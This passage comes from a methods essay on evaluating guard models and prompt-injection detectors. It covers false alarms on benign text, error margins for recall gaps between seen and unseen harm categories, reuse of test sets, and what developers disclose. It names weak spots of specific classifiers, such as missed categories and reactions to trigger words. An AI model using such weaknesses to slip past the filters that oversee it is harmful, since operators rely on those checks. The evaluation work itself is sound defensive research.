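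ProtectAI v2 shows the effect of hard benign text most clearly, since its FPR is about three times as high on NotInject as on ordinary text. Its false alarms on NotInject also tend to have high scores. Biswas measured an FPR of 46.0% there with a threshold of 0.028, and Li and Liu found 43.4%, apparently with the default threshold of 0.5. Very few of the 339 sentences therefore score between 0.028 and 0.5, and an operator would have to raise the threshold well above 0.5 to remove most of the false alarms.

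The figures for Prompt Guard may reflect how its labels were interpreted more than how well it detects attacks. It has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and Jacob and colleagues found that it labelled even "hello!" an injection. Meta's developers told them that the jailbreak label was closer to what they meant by injection. Using only that label, they measured an FPR of 2.9% at the default threshold, though on different benign text from Li and Liu's. If Li and Liu counted both labels as attacks, that could explain much of the 73.2%.

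Llama Guard 3 flagged only one sentence in NotInject, but it missed 72% of the attacks. Its policy covers harmful content, so words like "ignore" were not a strong signal for it. A benign test set is hard only for classifiers designed to detect the kind of harm its text resembles.

The same limit applies to the newest results. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which, like ShieldGemma, raised no false alarms on NotInject. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 113 sentences with one trigger word and four of the 113 with three. IBM's Granite model flagged two and twelve, respectively. These increases suggest that both models react to the trigger words to some extent. All four are general guard models, and their low false positive rates on NotInject don't show how they treat harmless questions about drugs or weapons, which XSTest matches more closely.

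Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes XSTest in a comparison of current guard models. It reports recall and the share of safe prompts each model allows as separate figures, because F1 doesn't show which kind of error a model makes. Most models used their own template, but those that accept a custom policy got one from Artificial Analysis that explicitly permits educational and fictional mentions of sensitive subjects. Many XSTest prompts are of this kind, so the policy's wording could account for part of any advantage those models have.

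Benign text can also trigger false positives because of its length. *PIShield* (2025) reports that several injection detectors have extremely high FPRs on long benign documents but lower ones on shorter text. Test sets of single sentences, such as XSTest and NotInject, can't detect this problem.

### Benign text for each held-out category

A held-out category needs its own benign examples that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. Suppose developers hold out self-harm and compare two classifiers. Classifier A flags any mention of self-harm, while classifier B distinguishes requests for methods from requests for support.

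| Test prompts | Flagged by A | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts about self-harm | 98% | 85% |
| Benign prompts on other subjects | 1% | 1% |
| Benign prompts about self-harm | 95% | 6% |

Classifier A looks better if the last row is left out, but that row shows that it blocks nearly everyone who asks how to help a friend. General benign text can't reveal this problem because it rarely mentions the held-out subject.

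Developers can pair each benign prompt with a harmful one that shares some of its wording, as Röttger and colleagues did, and count the pairs in which a classifier labels both prompts correctly. A filter that reacts only to the shared words gives both prompts the same label, so it never gets both right.

Kang and colleagues had a language model rewrite each unsafe example to comply with the rule. This makes it practical to cover hundreds of categories, but it may leave stylistic traces that help a classifier tell the safe examples from the unsafe ones. On their benchmark, guard models tended to miss violations more often than they raised false alarms. Any attempt to raise recall on unfamiliar rules is still likely to cause some false alarms, as it did when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B with altered policies.

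Benign examples also matter in training. Li and Liu added 435 generated examples to a training set of about 76,000. The new examples were apparently all attacks, in formats such as e-mail, tables and web pages. They raised recall from 70.2% to 76.0%, but also raised the FPR on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%. Li and Liu then ran the detector on each token in its vocabulary separately and had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless examples around the tokens the detector had flagged as attacks. After they retrained the detector from scratch with these examples, the FPR on NotInject was 12.7% and recall was 77.4%.

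That FPR is probably somewhat lower than it would be on a fully unseen kind of benign text. Li and Liu avoided training their detector on NotInject itself, but the 1,000 training examples came from the same language model as NotInject and followed the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words per example.

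## How uncertain a measured gap is

A recall figure from held-out categories is uncertain in two ways. It can be inaccurate for those categories, because the developers tested only a sample of the prompts that people might write. It can also be a poor guide to the next new category, because recall varies between categories. Testing more prompts helps with the first problem, but only testing more held-out categories helps with the second.

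In this invented example, developers hold out five categories in turn and test each with 20 harmful prompts. The classifier catches 19, 18, 16, 12 and 5 of them, or 70 out of 100. The usual measure of sampling error is the standard error, which is roughly how far an estimate tends to miss the true value. For a share r of n independent prompts it is

SE = √( r(1 − r) / n )

which is 4.6 points here. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so recall on these five categories is 70%, give or take 9 points.

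For categories in general, the sample is the five recall figures (95%, 90%, 80%, 60% and 25%), not the 100 prompts. Their standard deviation is 28.5 points, and dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 12.7 points. With so few values, the multiplier also rises from 1.96 to 2.78, so the margin is 35 points either way. A prediction for one particular new category is even less certain, because that category might be unusual. Its margin is 2.78 × 28.5 × √(1 + 1/5), or 87 points, which covers every possible recall from 0% to 100%.

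The table shows the standard error of average recall for other test designs, if recall varied as much between categories as it does here.

| Design | Prompts in total | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 categories, 20 prompts each | 100 | 12.7 |
| 5 categories, 2,000 prompts each | 10,000 | 12.1 |
| 20 categories, 5 prompts each | 100 | 7.2 |
| 20 categories, 20 prompts each | 400 | 6.4 |

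Using a hundred times as many prompts from the same five categories hardly reduces the uncertainty in the measured gap. Spreading the original 100 prompts over 20 categories reduces it a lot, although five prompts give only a very rough estimate for any single category.

All of this assumes that the next category comes from the same pool as the held-out ones. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, state the same assumption for leave-one-domain-out testing, the image-classification counterpart of holding out a category or dataset. But developers usually hold out categories for which they have labelled data, and a harm that first appears next year may have little in common with those, a source of uncertainty that no standard error includes.

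### The margin on a 57-point gap

The gap between two separate sets of prompts has the standard error

SE = √( r₁(1 − r₁)/n₁ + r₂(1 − r₂)/n₂ )

Young reported that Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of 1,300 public prompts and 33.8% of 145 new ones. These are accuracies, but the formula for their uncertainty is the same as for recall.

√( 0.910 × 0.090/1,300 + 0.338 × 0.662/145 ) = √( 0.000063 + 0.001543 ) = 0.040

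The gap is therefore 57.2 points, plus or minus about 8 points. The small set contributes 96% of the variance (the square of the standard error), so testing more public prompts would barely narrow the interval.

The formula treats the 145 new prompts as independent, but they fall into nine categories, with about 16 prompts in each on average. If a guard model misses one request with a business framing, it will probably miss the next one too, so the second adds less information than a prompt from another category would. The design effect is the factor by which this clustering multiplies the variance:

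1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per category, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts in the same category. ρ is 0 if the category makes no difference and 1 if a model gets each category either all right or all wrong. With m = 16 and an assumed ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.2 = 4. The standard error on the small set doubles from 3.9 to 7.9 points, as if the set had only 36 independent prompts, and the margin on the gap grows to about 15 points.

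Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect of clustering on three tests of language models.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Increase in standard error | Implied ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 reading passages | 3.05 times | about 0.5 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 maths problems, each in ten languages | 1.88 times | about 0.3 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 reading passages | 1.10 times | about 0.1 |

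The last column comes from putting the average cluster size into the design effect and solving for ρ. A value of 0.2 is within this range, but it may be too low for Young's prompts. By the earlier rough estimate, the nine models got about 15% of the disguised prompts right and 92% of the rest. Differences that large between categories imply a ρ of about 0.5 and a margin of about 22 points. The categories are also uneven, with 47 prompts in the largest and 10 in most of the others, which widens the margin further. The public prompts are clustered too, which this calculation leaves out. A gap of 57 points still exceeds the margin after allowing for all of this, but many of the smaller gaps in the literature would not.

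Whether to correct for clustering by category depends on the question. The margin of 8 points is right for judging how Qwen3Guard-8B does on these nine categories only. The wider margins apply if the nine are taken as a sample of the ways someone might disguise a request.

Developers who have the individual results don't need to assume a value for ρ. Miller's clustered standard error comes from the results themselves, and for a recall figure it amounts to this:

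1. For each category, take the number of prompts caught and subtract the number that the classifier would have caught at its average recall.
2. Square these differences and add them up.
3. Take the square root and divide by the total number of prompts.

In the five-category example, the differences are 5, 4, 2, −2 and −9, which gives √130/100, or 11.4 points. This is lower than the 12.7 points found above because the method is meant for large numbers of clusters and gives too small an answer when there are few. Clusters can also be translations of one prompt, as in MGSM, or prompts built on one template.

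### Categories with ten prompts

The formula for a single share fails when a classifier catches none or all of the prompts in a category. If it catches 0 of 10, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though recall were certainly 0%.

The exact method finds the values of recall that could plausibly have produced the result. If true recall is r, the chance of catching none of ten independent prompts is (1 − r)¹⁰. At a recall of 31%, that chance is 0.69¹⁰, or about 2.4%. A 95% interval leaves out 2.5% at each end, so 0 of 10 is compatible with a true recall of up to about 31%. By the same reasoning, 10 of 10 is compatible with a recall as low as 69%.

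The upper limit on recall falls slowly as prompts are added. Most of the models in Young's study seem to have caught none of the 28 prompts with a business framing, which is compatible with a recall of up to 12%. A model would have to miss all of 72 prompts to bring the limit below 5%.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. A guard model that flagged none of Young's ten new benign prompts could still have a false positive rate of 31% on such prompts, which would make it unusable in most products.

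### An interval that leaves out the datasets

Fomin reports a pooled AUC of 0.912 for his probe on unseen datasets, with a 95% interval of 0.911 to 0.915. He uses DeLong's method, a standard formula that treats every prompt as an independent draw, so the interval is narrow with 105,034 prompts. It shows how much the AUC might change with new prompts from the same 17 datasets in the same proportions, but not how the probe would perform on a new dataset. Accuracy varied widely even among the 17, from 43% to almost 100%.

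Recall on the six all-harmful datasets shows how much uncertainty the interval leaves out. Together they contain 23,120 prompts, of which the probe caught 75%. Treating the prompts as independent gives a margin of 0.6 points. Treating the six datasets as the sample gives an average recall of 73%, with a margin of 22 points. A rough 95% prediction interval for recall on a seventh dataset of this kind runs from 14% to 100%. The 22-point margin and the prediction interval both assume that recall is normally distributed across datasets, which six values can't confirm, so they indicate only the scale of the uncertainty.

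### Resampling whole categories

Bootstrapping is another way to get an interval. It draws a random sample from the results, with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this thousands of times. The interval is the middle 95% of the recalculated scores. Young did this with 10,000 samples of 1,445 prompts each and got an interval of 83.4% to 87.1% for Qwen3Guard-8B's overall accuracy. The prompts are drawn individually, so almost every sample contains all the categories in nearly the same proportions, and the interval doesn't reflect differences between them.

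To include those differences, developers can draw whole categories instead:

1. From the nine held-out categories, draw nine at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Keep all the prompts of each category drawn, counting them again if the category appears again.
3. Recalculate the seen score, the unseen score and the gap.
4. Repeat several thousand times.

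A bootstrap for leave-one-dataset-out testing should resample whole datasets. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for simple averages, because the clustered standard error formula also estimates their uncertainty. Bootstrapping is more useful for AUC and F1, which aren't averages over prompts.

Resampling can't make up for a shortage of categories. In the five-category example, it gives a standard error of 11.4 points, the same underestimate as the clustered formula. It also doesn't retrain the classifiers. In a leave-one-out test, each category is also part of the training data for the other classifiers, so a different set of categories would have produced different classifiers. An interval based on fixed scores omits this variation.

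### Comparing two classifiers on the same prompts

If two classifiers are tested on the same prompts, developers can compare them prompt by prompt. Some prompts are hard for both, and in the comparison that shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose the first classifier alone catches b of the n prompts and the second alone catches c. The difference in recall is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is

SE = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

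The prompts that both catch or both miss count only towards n.

Islam and Surdeanu's copyright test had at least 31 prompts, as worked out earlier. If it had exactly 31, the classifier caught 24 when copyright was in training and 14 when it was held out. Treating the two results as independent gives a drop of 32 points, plus or minus 23. The paired margin depends on which prompts each version caught.

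| Overlap | Caught only with copyright in training | Caught only without it | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible | 10 | 0 | 16 |
| Smallest possible | 17 | 7 | 29 |

An exact version of McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where two classifiers differ, gives p = 0.002 in the first case and p = 0.06 in the second. We would need the saved verdicts, not just the published scores, to tell which case is closer to the truth. Pairing narrows the interval only when the two classifiers tend to succeed on the same prompts. Miller expects this even of unrelated models, and it is very likely for two versions of one classifier.

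Young used McNemar's test to compare the guard models. With 45 pairs among the ten models, a few differences would appear significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so Young lowered the level to 0.05/45, or about 0.1%. The test still treats prompts as independent. If the prompts are clustered, developers can apply Miller's three steps to the differences between the two classifiers instead of to recall.

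Developers can also work out beforehand how small a gap their test could detect. Suppose a held-out category has 100 prompts and the two versions of a classifier disagree on 20 of them. The test then has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 points, by Miller's formula for sample size. Detecting 5 points with the same rate of disagreement would take about 620 independent prompts. Finding no significant gap on a category of 30 prompts is therefore weak evidence that no gap exists.

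### Repeated training runs

Fine-tuning is partly random, for example in the order of the training examples, so two runs on identical data can give different unseen scores. If developers train one classifier with self-harm examples and one without, part of the gap between their scores may be due to chance. Developers can address this by training several of each with different random seeds. Repeated runs are unnecessary for Fomin's main probe, because the same data always produce the same weights.

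Choosing the settings also involves chance. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their whole study three times, drawing new settings, starting weights and data splits each time, and reported the standard error across the repeats. They trained 45,900 networks in total, which would be impossible with guard models of several billion parameters.

Five runs with different seeds on five held-out categories produce 25 recall figures, but these still come from only five categories. Developers should average the runs for each prompt, then calculate the standard error across categories. Miller gives similar advice for language models that answer each question several times. When a model's verdict is a single token, he recommends using the token's probability, which removes the randomness of sampling. Llama Guard 3's score already uses this probability. Young instead sampled one verdict per prompt, at a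 setting that leaves a little randomness.

### The average and the worst category

An average can hide a category in which the classifier fails, and users who want help with that kind of harm will send all their prompts in that category. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested 121 language models and compared each model's best and worst categories within a test. The difference averaged 47.0 points on jailbreaks and 13.6 on text in unfamiliar styles. These are chat models, not safety classifiers, but the same calculation can be applied to a classifier's recall.

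The lowest of several noisy recall figures is usually below the true recall for that category. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 80% in each of ten categories, and each category has ten test prompts. The lowest score among the ten will average about 59%. With 200 prompts per category, it will average about 76%. Developers can check whether a category is as weak as it looks by testing the classifier on new prompts from that category.

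Intervals for the worst category, or for the difference between best and worst, can also be misleading. Deniz and colleagues give an interval of 38.9 to 47.1 for the 47.0-point gap, so nearly all of it lies below the estimate. Resampling categories could cause this lopsidedness, because a resample can leave out the best or worst category but can't add a more extreme one.

### Reusing the unseen set

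Unseen text becomes validation data once evaluators use the classifier's scores on it to re-tune a threshold, choose which trained version to keep, or decide which categories to report.

Choosing the best of several versions can inflate the measured accuracy by as much as the sampling error. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a classifier on Young's 145 new prompts, and all 20 have a true accuracy of 34%. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 41% by luck. The inflation would be smaller in practice, because versions of one classifier tend to fail on the same prompts.

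Fomin's appendix can be used to estimate, on real data, how much measured accuracy rises when the layer and token position are chosen using the test results. He tested seven combinations of the two on every unseen dataset. The combination he used in his main results averaged 80.6% accuracy across the 17 datasets. Choosing the single best combination overall would raise this to 81.4%, and choosing the best one for each dataset would raise it to 85.8%, a gain of more than five points with no new training data or method. Fomin didn't choose combinations this way, and for his main probe he kept the last layer even though another had a slightly better weighted score.

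Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found the same pattern in image classification in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*. They compared settings chosen on validation images from the training domains with settings chosen on the test domain. Choosing settings separately for each test domain inflated accuracy by 0.07 to 1.26 points. When the same settings were used for three test domains, the inflation fell by 35% to 79%. They therefore recommend testing each trained model on several unseen domains.

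Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call selection on the test domain an "oracle" method and don't consider it valid benchmarking. They ask researchers who use it to label the results and limit access to the test domain. In their own oracle runs, they allowed 20 settings per algorithm and no early stopping. They also mention adding random noise to each score before the developers see it, which makes it harder to fit a classifier to the test set over many attempts.

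Using the test domain to choose settings can inflate results enough to change a conclusion. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* looked at earlier claims on Colored MNIST, an image benchmark with a planted shortcut. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), most of the reported gains disappeared once researchers chose settings without the test domain.

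That paper's alternative is to reserve one domain for validation, separate from the training and test domains. *OoD-Bench* (2021) does much the same. In safety work, developers could train on nine categories, choose the settings and threshold on a tenth, and test once on the rest. If they reserved several categories for validation, they would also have to decide whether to choose the version with the best average or the one with the best worst case, since these may differ. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time series, lists these as two separate selection rules.

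A single validation category may be a poor guide to the others. The more thorough method is to repeat leave-one-category-out testing inside the training data. With 12 categories and 10 candidate settings, developers would hold out each category in turn for testing. For each setting, they would then train 11 classifiers, each leaving out one of the remaining categories. With a final training run for each test category, that makes 12 × (11 × 10 + 1) = 1,332 runs. For a large guard model, reserving a few categories for validation is the realistic option. If developers change the classifier after seeing its score on the test categories, they need new test categories for the next test.

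## What a trustworthy report contains

Readers can't tell from a final score how often the developers looked at the unseen set or what text they used to choose the threshold, unless the developers publish this information. Ten items cover the main ways to misread a gap between seen and unseen scores.

1. What the developers held out, and at which level. "Tested on unseen data" can mean a new dataset full of familiar harms, but a reader could take it to mean a new kind of harm. Developers should also name any similar material that stayed in training.
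2. What they know about the training data. If they can't tell whether the classifier or its underlying language model trained on a test set, they should write "unknown". A reader who finds nothing on the subject may assume that the test was new to the model.
3. Which overlap checks they ran, and how many test prompts had a match. The word "decontaminated" could suggest that paraphrases and translations are gone too, when the developers searched only for identical strings of words.
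4. When they fixed the threshold, and on what text. Without this, a reader can mistake the best result after re-tuning for the result an operator would get on the first day.
5. Recall and FPR, each for seen and unseen inputs. With only accuracy or F1, a change in class mix can pass for a failure to generalise. With only recall, a classifier that has started flagging everything can pass for a robust one.
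6. The number of prompts behind each rate, and an interval. An FPR of 0% on ten prompts otherwise looks as good as 0% on ten thousand. The developers should also state whether the interval treats prompts or categories as the sample.
7. The result for every category, including the worst. A reader who has only the average will expect roughly that result everywhere.
8. Which benign texts they used. An FPR of 1% on general-knowledge questions gives no assurance about questions on self-harm.
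9. Baselines. Without the score of an untuned base model, it is hard to tell a weak classifier from a hard test. The scores of filters that flag everything or nothing show which results need no skill at all.
10. How many times they ran the unseen test before the final run, and what they changed each time. Otherwise the best of twenty attempts looks like the first.

### An invented example

Suppose a team trains a small classifier on eight categories of harm and holds out each one in turn. Everything in the next two tables is invented.

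| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Held out | one category at a time, from both training and validation data; same sources and same policy throughout |
| Training data | 40,000 labelled prompts from two public collections; pretraining data of the base model unknown |
| Overlap | 37 test prompts dropped because they shared most of their words with a training prompt; no check for paraphrases |
| Threshold | chosen for each trained version to flag 1% of general benign validation prompts; no change afterwards |
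| Test prompts | 200 harmful and 200 benign per category, the benign ones on the same subject |
| Baselines | untuned base model, at an average FPR of 7% on the same prompts: recall 72%; filter that flags everything: recall 100%, FPR 100% |
| Earlier unseen tests | one, on violence and fraud only, after which the team shortened the training |

| Category | Recall, seen | Recall, unseen | FPR, seen | FPR, unseen |
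|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 96% | 94% | 2% | 4% |
| Fraud | 93% | 90% | 3% | 5% |
| Hate speech | 94% | 89% | 4% | 6% |
| Drugs | 92% | 88% | 3% | 9% |
| Self-harm | 95% | 84% | 3% | 14% |
| Privacy | 90% | 80% | 2% | 6% |
| Gambling | 90% | 63% | 4% | 7% |
| Copyright | 86% | 52% | 3% | 5% |
| Average | 92% | 80% | 3% | 7% |
| 95% margin, in points | 3 | 12 | 1 | 3 |

The margins of error are calculated with the eight categories as the sample. Recall falls by an average of 12 points, give or take 10. For another category of the same kind, the 95% prediction interval for unseen recall is 43% to 100%.

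Here is a claim that these numbers support, beside an overclaim drawn from the same numbers.

| Supported | Overclaim |
|---|---|
| When the team removed a category from training, average recall on it fell from 92% to 80%, and false alarms on harmless prompts about the same subject rose from 3% to 7%. Recall stayed at 80% or more in six categories but fell to 63% on gambling and 52% on copyright. | The classifier blocks 80% of unknown threats with a false-positive rate of 1%. |

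The 80% and the 1% are both in the tables, but they come from different tests. The 1% is the false positive rate on general benign text, which the team used to set the threshold. The rate was 7% on harmless prompts about the held-out subjects, and 14% on those about self-harm. "Unknown threats" is also too broad, because the sources and the policy were familiar and the prediction interval is very wide.

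The team disclosed an earlier test, which meant that violence and fraud were no longer fully unseen in the final run. Readers can therefore exclude those two categories, which gives an average unseen recall of 76%.

### The harmonic mean

Anyone choosing among a dozen classifiers would like one number for each. A candidate comes from generalised zero-shot learning, a field in which a model has to recognise both the classes in its training data and classes for which it had no examples. Researchers there often combine the seen score S and the unseen score U in a harmonic mean:

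H = 2SU / (S + U)

| Classifier | Seen | Unseen | Ordinary average | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 60% | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| B | 80% | 75% | 77.5% | 77.4% |

The ordinary average, m, doesn't distinguish A from B. The harmonic mean, H, equals m − (S − U)²/(4m), where S is the seen score and U is the unseen score, so the penalty grows with the square of the gap between them. It lowers A's score by 4 points and B's by almost nothing.

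A may still be the better choice. If the scores are recall and one harmful prompt in ten is of an unfamiliar kind, A catches 91.5% of all harmful prompts and B catches 79.5%. A stays ahead until half of the harmful prompts are unfamiliar. H treats the two scores symmetrically regardless of the mix of traffic, and it doesn't show results for individual categories or the number of prompts.

The worst fault of H in this setting is that it ignores false alarms when S and U are recall, so a filter that flags everything has an H of 100%. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, the untuned Llama-3.2-1B, which flags nearly everything, has the highest H for Aegis 2.0 and FinancialRisk, at 98%. Granite-Guardian-8B, the best of the five guards on this measure, has an H of 81%.

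The problem is smaller in zero-shot learning because a model that assigns too many images to the new classes gets more of the old ones wrong, which lowers S. Developers of safety classifiers can get some of the same protection by computing H from balanced accuracy, which gives a score of 50% to the filter that flags everything. They would still need to report the four rates alongside H.

### Ranking by the smallest gap

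A classifier with a low seen score will also have a small gap, because the gap can't be larger than the seen score. A classifier that catches 20% of familiar harmful prompts and none of the unfamiliar ones has a gap of 20 points. Classifier A above catches 60% of the unfamiliar prompts, but ranks lower by gap because its gap is 35 points. Some evaluators still treat a small gap as the mark of a good classifier, as Young did in suggesting two guard models for use against new attacks.

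The same thing happens with real guard models. These are the recall figures that Liu and colleagues report for two of them.

| Guard model | Recall, Aegis 2.0 | Recall, FinancialRisk | Gap, in points | Precision, FinancialRisk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 67% | 58% | 9 | 58% |
| Granite-Guardian-8B | 90% | 74% | 16 | 96% |

The Llama model has the smallest recall gap of the five guards, but Granite Guardian catches more harmful prompts on both sets and raises far fewer false alarms on FinancialRisk. The smaller gap is therefore not a good reason for a bank to choose the Llama model over Granite Guardian.

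Ranking classifiers by gap also gives developers a bad incentive, since they can shrink the gap by making a classifier worse on seen categories. The gap is more useful for studying a single design, for example to check whether a training change improved results on unseen categories without worsening them on seen ones.

### Averages over public test sets

The most common single number is an average F1 over several public test sets. Artificial Analysis used such an average as the headline figure in its comparison of guard models, which it made in partnership with NVIDIA and which includes several NVIDIA models. Artificial Analysis states that it conducted the analysis independently, and it published the prompts it wrote for the models, so others can check or repeat much of the work.

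The average gives equal weight to WildGuardTest (1,699 prompts), ToxicChat (5,083) and XSTest (450). This was meant to stop ToxicChat from dominating, but it also makes one XSTest prompt count about eleven times as much as one ToxicChat prompt.

F1 also depends on the class mix, which differs between the sets. About 7% of ToxicChat is toxic, while 44% of the XSTest prompts are unsafe. A classifier with a recall of 80% and an FPR of 5% on both would have an F1 of 65 on ToxicChat and 86 on XSTest. If its FPR doubled to 10%, F1 would fall by 14 points on ToxicChat and 3 on XSTest. The average therefore depends heavily on how often a classifier wrongly flags ToxicChat's ordinary chat prompts.

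The sets also reflect different policies. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much that matters by reporting the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter model in each of its two modes.

| Mode | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict ("controversial" counts as unsafe) | 91.4 | 68.8 | 80.1 |
| Loose ("controversial" counts as safe) | 76.0 | 81.3 | 78.7 |

The model and its verdicts are the same in both rows. Strict mode suits Aegis, which has the stricter labels, and loose mode suits OpenAI Moderation. The averages differ by less than 2 points, so a reader who saw only the averages would think the choice of mode hardly mattered.

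An average over public test sets cannot replace a score on unseen data, because a set can be familiar to one model and new to another. WildGuardTest is probably close to WildGuard's training data, since both come from the research institute Ai2. ShieldGemma had the opposite problem, because Artificial Analysis gave it one broad guideline that covers more than the four policies its developers advertise. Its score therefore partly measures how well it handles an unfamiliar policy. A column marking each set as seen, unseen or unknown for each model would make the comparison easier to interpret.

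Artificial Analysis gives separate figures for recall and for safe prompts allowed. These are a better basis for choosing a classifier, since an operator who knows which error is worse can start from them.

### What developers publish now

The table compares classification results that three developers published with their guard models. The sources are Meta's *Llama-Guard-4-12B* model card, the main results in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, and OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025).

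| Item | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard | gpt-oss-safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of hold-out | none | none | none |
| Training data | general description | size, languages and methods | almost nothing |
| Overlap checks | none | none | none |
| Threshold or mode | none | both modes | none |
| Recall and FPR | both | mostly F1 | accuracy and F1 only |
| Prompt counts | none | for some sets | none |
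| Intervals | none | none | none |
| Results by category | average only | for naming the category | none |
| Test sets | in-house | mostly public | one internal, two public |
| Baselines | Llama Guard 3 | seven other guard models | untuned gpt-oss, GPT-5 |
| Earlier unseen tests | none | none | none |

Each of the three has something the others lack, but none separates seen from unseen inputs, so none supports a claim about generalisation by itself.

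Meta is the only one to report recall and FPR together. On English text, Llama Guard 4 catches 69% of unsafe responses at an FPR of 11%. Both figures are unweighted averages over thirteen categories and exclude the fourteenth, code interpreter abuse. The model could average 69% while catching nothing in one category and 75% in each of the others. Average recall for seven other languages is 43%, but Meta averages over languages there, so the 26-point difference doesn't measure only the effect of language.

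Meta leaves out competing models because their policies differ from its own. That is a sound reason not to rank them on Meta's test, but Meta could still compare its classifier with an untuned Llama model that had the same policy in its prompt.

OpenAI does report results for the untuned models. On its internal test, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard labels 46.3% of inputs correctly, against 32.5% for the model it was built on. An input counts as correct only if the model gets the label right under every policy in the prompt, so these figures are not accuracy on individual policies. With ten policies, a model that was right 93% of the time on each, with independent errors, would score 48%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or state whether the model had trained on them. On ToxicChat, the gain over the untuned model is smaller, with F1 rising from 76.7 to 79.3.

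Tables in the same document show, for each category of harm, such as self-harm and extremism, how often the model avoids unsafe answers when used as a chatbot. OpenAI advises against using it that way. A hurried reader could mistake these figures for the classifier's recall by category.

In the Qwen Team's tests, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard identified most categories of unsafe text well but not copyright, which the team attributes to the small number of examples. LEG, the small classifier that Islam and Surdeanu tested, also had trouble with copyright, and an average over categories would have hidden both weaknesses.

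Developers of later models have begun to report missed harmful prompts and blocked benign prompts separately. The model card for *DARWIN-Guard*, which builds on Qwen3Guard, plots recall on harmful prompts against the share of benign prompts that the model lets through, and gives the gain over Qwen3Guard on harmful test sets.

Outside evaluators can supply some of the missing information. Harsh and colleagues publish recall by category for all 14 of their models. ShieldGemma-2B's recall ranges from 96% on suicide and self-harm to 14% on profanity, and Granite-Guardian-8B's ranges from 93% on suicide and self-harm to 52% on threats. ShieldGemma was trained to detect harassment, but its recall on that category is 16.5%. Many of the test labels came from an automatic toxicity score, so different definitions probably explain part of the low recall.

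The confusion matrices also imply a false positive rate of about 27% and a recall of 33% for Llama Guard 4, compared with Meta's figures of 11% and 69%. The two tests used different texts, labels and policies, so the comparison can't show how much worse the model did because the inputs were unseen.

Research papers on generalisation come closer to a full report. Fomin's paper covers the level of the hold-out, overlap, baselines and the results for each dataset, and he releases his code. That openness lets readers find the inconsistencies between his tables.

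### Reporting guidance

Official guidance covers many of these items in general terms. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from ten members including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, published guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators define what they measure before they start, consider contamination and the number of test items, and use baselines where these help. It also closely matches the tenth item above, recommending that evaluators who adjust their procedure between runs record what they changed, why, and how the results changed.

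The guidance mostly covers tests of what language models can do. It excludes safeguard testing and the interpretation of results, so it gives no rule for held-out categories or for what claims a gap between seen and unseen performance can support.

This section builds on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026 and described consistent evaluation practices as only beginning to emerge. In a separate announcement, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can mix up different notions of performance and misstate uncertainty. Readers make both mistakes when they take an interval that covers new prompts from the same categories and apply it to new categories.

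Researchers have also proposed checklists. *EvalCards* (2025) argues that reporting standards have fallen behind the spread of language models. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks evaluators who compare models to explain which datasets, prompts and scoring rules they held constant, and how uncertainty could affect the ranking. For a table of guard models, the explanation would include how the evaluators counted "controversial" verdicts.

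Developers don't necessarily fill in a checklist just because it exists. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with one such standard for chemical and biological risks. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but many were inconsistent and a few were missing from every report. The model reports came out before the standard, so the comparison shows what developers disclosed without it, not whether it has since changed their habits.

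### Cost and disclosure

Developers have two reasonable objections to a full report. Holding out each of eight categories in turn takes nine training runs, including the one with all the data, which is expensive for a large guard model. A table of weak categories could also show attackers where to try first.

Only a few of the ten items require extra computing power. The developers already know how they set the threshold, how many prompts they used and how often they ran the test, so they only need to write it down. Designs that use less computing power can supply part of the remaining information.

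- Remove categories in pairs. Eight categories then need five runs instead of nine. If the two categories in a pair are related, the test is harsher, because the classifier loses the neighbour as well.
- Remove several categories at once, chosen at random, as Islam and Surdeanu did with four topics. This takes two runs but leaves most categories untested.
- Run the full rotation on a small version of the model, then repeat it for two categories at full size. If the losses on those two differ a lot between the versions, the small model is a poor guide.

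Developers should state which design they used, since a partial test supports a narrower claim.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), the standard behind the comparison of model reports, recommends that developers leave sensitive details out of the public version, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. The developers of a guard model could do the same with results by category. For the invented classifier, they could publish the averages, report that unseen recall was at least 80% in six of eight categories and 52% in the lowest, and have the independent body confirm the full table.

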